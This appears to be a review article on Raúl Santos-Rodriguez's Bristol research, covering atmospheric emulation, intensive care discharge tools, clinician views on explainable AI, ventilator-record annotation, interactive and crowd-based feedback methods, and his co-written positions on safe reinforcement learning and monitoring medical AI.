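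In a conference abstract, *From regional to global emulation*, Clark, Fillola and colleagues (2026) reported that what GATES learns about the wind in one region doesn't carry over well to another. *From Regional to Global* (2026) gives figures for South America, East Asia, South Asia and North Africa. In South America, the local model had a mean squared error of 9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 53 × 10⁻⁷ for the East Asian model. The East Asian model's footprints overlapped the true ones just as well, so it had roughly the right area but the wrong strengths.

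Mixed training data helped considerably. A model trained only on the other three regions had an error of 12 in South America. This matters for the global monitoring project that Santos-Rodriguez began leading in October 2026, because such a system would have to work in places with few or no training footprints. In South Asia, the model trained without data from the region had a slightly lower error than the local one, 19 against 20. The researchers want to investigate this result further.

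## Fellowship research on how people teach and question AI systems

When the University of Bristol announced Santos-Rodriguez's Turing fellowship in November 2020, it set out a plan to make annotations traceable and to let people give AI systems richer feedback than a fixed set of labels. A label doesn't record who chose it, how sure they were or what they looked at. Under the plan, people who compile datasets would be able to report how they collected the annotations, and developers could automatically assess how useful the annotations were. Users would be able to correct a system and measure the effect of their corrections. The university also promised tools designed jointly with intensive care clinicians in Bristol, so that the software would adapt to the clinicians instead of the other way round.

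In his statement, Santos-Rodriguez criticised systems that rely on annotations "that are not traceable and whose quality is difficult to assess". He wanted annotations to become "a way for humans and machines to interact in more meaningful ways" and hoped to show that this was viable. The university wrote the words "exceptional" and "world-class" in the announcement.

### What intensive care clinicians want from an explanation

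The work with the hospital began before the fellowship. *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* (McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed using patient records, for finding patients who are ready to leave intensive care. Santos-Rodriguez and the Bristol clinician Christopher Bourdeaux were among the co-authors. Bourdeaux then led the SMARTT project to turn the method into a working tool, with £534,520 of public health research money between January 2021 and February 2025. According to University Hospitals Bristol and Weston NHS Foundation Trust's *SMARTT Critical Care Pathways*, doctors get the timing of discharge wrong for roughly one patient in four, which blocks a bed if the discharge is late and can put the patient back in intensive care if it is early.

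The same grant helped pay for a study of what clinicians need from "explainable" AI, meaning systems whose output comes with reasons. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses from one large teaching hospital in Bristol. They recruited the clinicians by word of mouth and met them online in two groups, for about 35 minutes each, using two invented patients as prompts. Each group spent the first 15 minutes on how they make decisions now and the other 20 on what information they would want from an AI system. Two researchers coded each transcript independently before the team agreed on common themes.

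Much of what the clinicians consider is missing from the measurements a model usually receives. One nurse described having the right numbers as "kind of stage 1". Staff are slower to discharge someone who has already returned from the ward several times than someone recovering from a first operation. They also look at the patient from the end of the bed, because charts capture behaviour such as delirium poorly. Discharge also requires a suitable ward bed, and perhaps specialist cover at the weekend.

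Several clinicians disliked the idea of software telling them what to do. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system". Another would distrust repeated messages that a patient was ready to leave, but would be more willing to trust a list of factors in favour of discharge. A nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". The clinicians wanted a short summary they could click for more detail, inside software they already used.

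But gentler wording may not solve the problem. The doctor who was uncomfortable with recommendations also worried that a list of three options could stop a clinician from thinking of a fourth. A colleague was less concerned and expected the team to "respectfully ignore" any suggestion that didn't fit the patient. Clark and colleagues recommend wording that prompts independent thought, and explanations that appear alongside end-of-bed observations. The second will be hard to do unless someone records those observations in a form software can use.

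Two group interviews with seven people are enough to show that a concern exists. If one nurse delays discharges because specialist teams don't work weekends, a designer who ignores staffing has overlooked a factor that affects discharges. But the sample is too small to show how common any concern is among intensive care staff, including care planning, which five of the seven raised. No consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, took part, and people in a group may echo one another. The study recorded which explanations clinicians expected to find useful, but only a trial with a working system could show whether these improve their decisions.

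In October 2026, *JMIR Human Factors* accepted what appears to be a revised version, Clark (2026), *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems*. The new title more accurately describes the work as a focus group study.

SMARTT became a dashboard that predicts which patients are ready to leave and helps staff coordinate the remaining tasks. In a summary in the Health Research Authority's *SMARTT Critical Care Pathways V1*, the team reports that it connected the system to NHS computers, evaluated its safety and efficacy, and secured money to develop it commercially into 2026. But the team said it would not put the tool into clinical practice during this research, and that doing so would need a separate application. Neither the authority nor the hospital trust reports that clinicians routinely use SMARTT.

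### Labels and rules for ventilator records

Marceli Wac, a Bristol doctoral researcher, worked with Santos-Rodriguez, Chris McWilliams and Bourdeaux on how clinicians pass information to AI systems. For Wac, Santos Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, they watched clinicians annotate patient records and drew up 11 requirements for better software. They then built a platform and reported their tests of it in Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets in Intensive Care*.

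The task was to mark the hours in which staff were weaning a patient off a ventilator, or gradually reducing the machine's support. The anonymised records covered 50 kinds of measurement, grouped by the hour. In the first stage of the test, clinicians marked individual hospital stays by hand. In the second, they wrote sets of rules, which the platform applied to all 1,967,145 patient-hours in the dataset. Each set took an average of 80 seconds to run.

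Finding annotators was difficult. The first email produced six consent forms and no annotations. The researchers sent a reminder, ran three workshops that counted towards trainees' portfolios, and recruited a member of the hospital's clinical staff to encourage her colleagues. Of the 28 people who enrolled, 20 contributed annotations. Twelve worked by hand and nine used rules, including one who did both. Those working by hand each had 40 stays to annotate and completed 3.9 on average. Such low participation is an obstacle for any plan that depends on clinicians teaching machines, and it makes rules appealing because they let nine people cover the whole dataset.

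Rules also produced more disagreement: any two sets of rules differed on 34% of hours on average, compared with about 16% for any two clinicians working by hand. The manual figure is uncertain because only four stays had more than one manual annotator. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, the two methods differed on only 5% of hours in the one stay that nine people had marked by hand. That result comes from a single patient, and without an independent record of the right answer, it doesn't prove that either majority was correct. Wac and colleagues suggest treating the rules as weak labels and combining them statistically, an approach Santos-Rodriguez had researched with his former supervisor.

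Another problem is that, on average, 64% of the rules in a clinician's final set used settings that staff choose, such as the ventilator's mode, and only 24% used measurements of the patient, such as heart rate. A model trained on these labels might learn more about how a particular hospital treats its patients than about how the patients are doing.

The clinicians said they felt competent with the software after 20 to 30 minutes and thought rules were a feasible way to annotate large datasets. They also wanted information that the records lacked, including clinical notes and the reason for admission. Their praise warrants some caution because the researchers had offered second-stage participants the chance to become co-authors.

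The platform makes annotations more traceable. Manual annotators were asked how confident they were and which measurements had led them to each label, and anyone can read a rule to see why it marked a certain hour. This falls short of the general reporting protocols that the university promised in 2020. The nine questions in *The Weak Supervision Landscape* go some way towards those, and other papers may go further. It is also unclear how far the platform resulted from the fellowship. Santos-Rodriguez helped design the study and revise the article, but the acknowledgements don't mention his award.

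### Teaching with arrows

The fellowship partly funded an experiment with a less familiar kind of annotation, which Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*. FACE shows people which changes would reverse a model's decision, but with this interface people give that kind of information to the model. The interface shows the training examples as points on a plot, and the user draws an arrow from a point in the direction where its class should change.

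An arrow doesn't specify where the boundary between the classes lies. It only tells the model that the probability of the point's present class should fall in that direction. If g is the slope of that probability along the arrow, the penalty added during training is in effect

1 + tanh(20g)

The function tanh changes smoothly from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes the change steep. If the probability falls at a rate of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04. If it rises at the same rate, the penalty is about 1.96. Training therefore pushes the model to agree with the arrows as well as with the ordinary labels.

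Users can pause training, add arrows and watch the boundary and the accuracy change when training resumes. This matches the fellowship's aim of letting people see what their feedback does. The demonstration was very simple, with artificial points in two dimensions, clearly separate classes and as few as nine examples, and the researchers report no study with users. Real data often has hundreds of dimensions, in which nobody can draw an arrow. For film reviews, Erskine and colleagues propose calculating the direction from pairs of an original review and a version that somebody has rewritten to reverse its opinion, but they don't give results for this.

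### Choosing what to ask a crowd

In reinforcement learning, the program, or agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward. People can speed up its learning by telling it whether an action was right, but their time is limited and some make mistakes. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses both problems. The fellowship also partly funded this work.

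Their method estimates how reliable each trainer is. If a trainer is correct with probability C, a verdict of "right" multiplies the weight of an action by C/(1 − C). This factor is 9 for a trainer who is correct 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is correct 60% of the time. For one who is correct only 30% of the time, it is about 0.43, so this person's approval counts against an action. In a test on a small version of Pacman, agents that assumed a fixed reliability of 80% did badly when the true figure was different. Agents that estimated the reliability did well throughout, though not as well as agents that knew the true figure.

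The method also chooses which actions to ask about, picking those where the agent is least sure whether the action is the best one available. Its measure of uncertainty peaks when the probability that an action is best equals one divided by the number of possible actions. With four actions, the peak is at 25%, the same as random guessing. The researchers relate this measure to Santos-Rodriguez's 2009 work on unequal costs, where uncertainty could also peak at a probability other than 50%.

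The researchers ran the tests with four simulated trainers instead of people. The trainers' answers were based on those of a program that had already learned the task, and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% or 30% of the time, depending on the trainer. In games with many routes to success, choosing the questions carefully was hardly better than asking at random. It helped more in games where the agent had to pass through particular squares.

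The most realistic test was controlling blood glucose in three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some preclinical trials. The table shows the share of time each patient's glucose stayed within the target range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
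| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from having feedback at all. For the adult, random questions added about 20 percentage points and better-chosen questions another 8. Real trainers may do worse than the simulated ones, because people often share misconceptions, whereas the simulated trainers made random mistakes. The learning algorithm keeps a separate entry for every situation and action, so it doesn't scale to complicated problems. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect feedback from people next.

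### Accountability, transparency and safety

Santos-Rodriguez's later public positions on these subjects come from texts he co-wrote, which show what he was willing to put his name to but not which ideas were his. The texts are about medical tools and reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence of his views on AI risk in general.

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Santos-Rodríguez and his Bristol colleague Taku Yamagata reviewed ways to make reinforcement learning (RL) safer. They found that researchers use "safe" in several senses, including consistent performance and obeying set limits. Their own definition allows for both, and adds that the system must have the right objectives and a way for people to intervene. They don't think an emergency stop alone makes a system safe, but they consider one "mandatory for all real-world RL applications".

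They write that having a person approve or replace every action would prevent all violations if that person were always right, but would be impractical in complex settings. On accountability, they point out that these systems are hard to explain because they make long sequences of decisions. One workaround is to let the system suggest an action and have a person decide. That person is then accountable and needs to know the reasons for the suggestion to choose well. They accept that many applications leave no time or place for this. They provide practitioners with a checklist that starts with the application's ethical requirements and ends with keeping records that let engineers find out why a system failed.

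The intensive care interviews show a weakness in that workaround. If a list of three options keeps a doctor from thinking of a fourth, the doctor is accountable for a decision that the software has narrowed. Giving reasons for each option doesn't fix this, because those reasons cover only the options on the list.

In January 2025 Santos-Rodriguez helped organise a week-long seminar on medical AI at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. He wrote the executive summary of the resulting report, *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical Decision Support Systems*, with Kacper Sokol, Julia Vogt and Sven Wellmann. The four organisers argue that medical AI needs thorough vetting, such as clinical trials and certification, before hospitals deploy it. They acknowledge that this process is so long and complex that many prototypes remain research tools indefinitely. They criticise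 the drive to replace clinicians with systems that match human performance on narrow tasks. They accept automation "when appropriate and desirable", but say developers should also build systems that support people's reasoning and leave responsibility with them.

Santos-Rodriguez also co-wrote, with fourteen others, a section on monitoring AI after hospitals start using it. According to the group, clinicians, researchers and patients care most about whether a tool stays safe but often lack the money and technical means to check, while vendors and large healthcare systems have the means but often little incentive. The group suggests that regulators may need to require monitoring, with standard measures and financial incentives. They see particular promise in public databases of how tools perform in practice, but don't specify who would pay for them.
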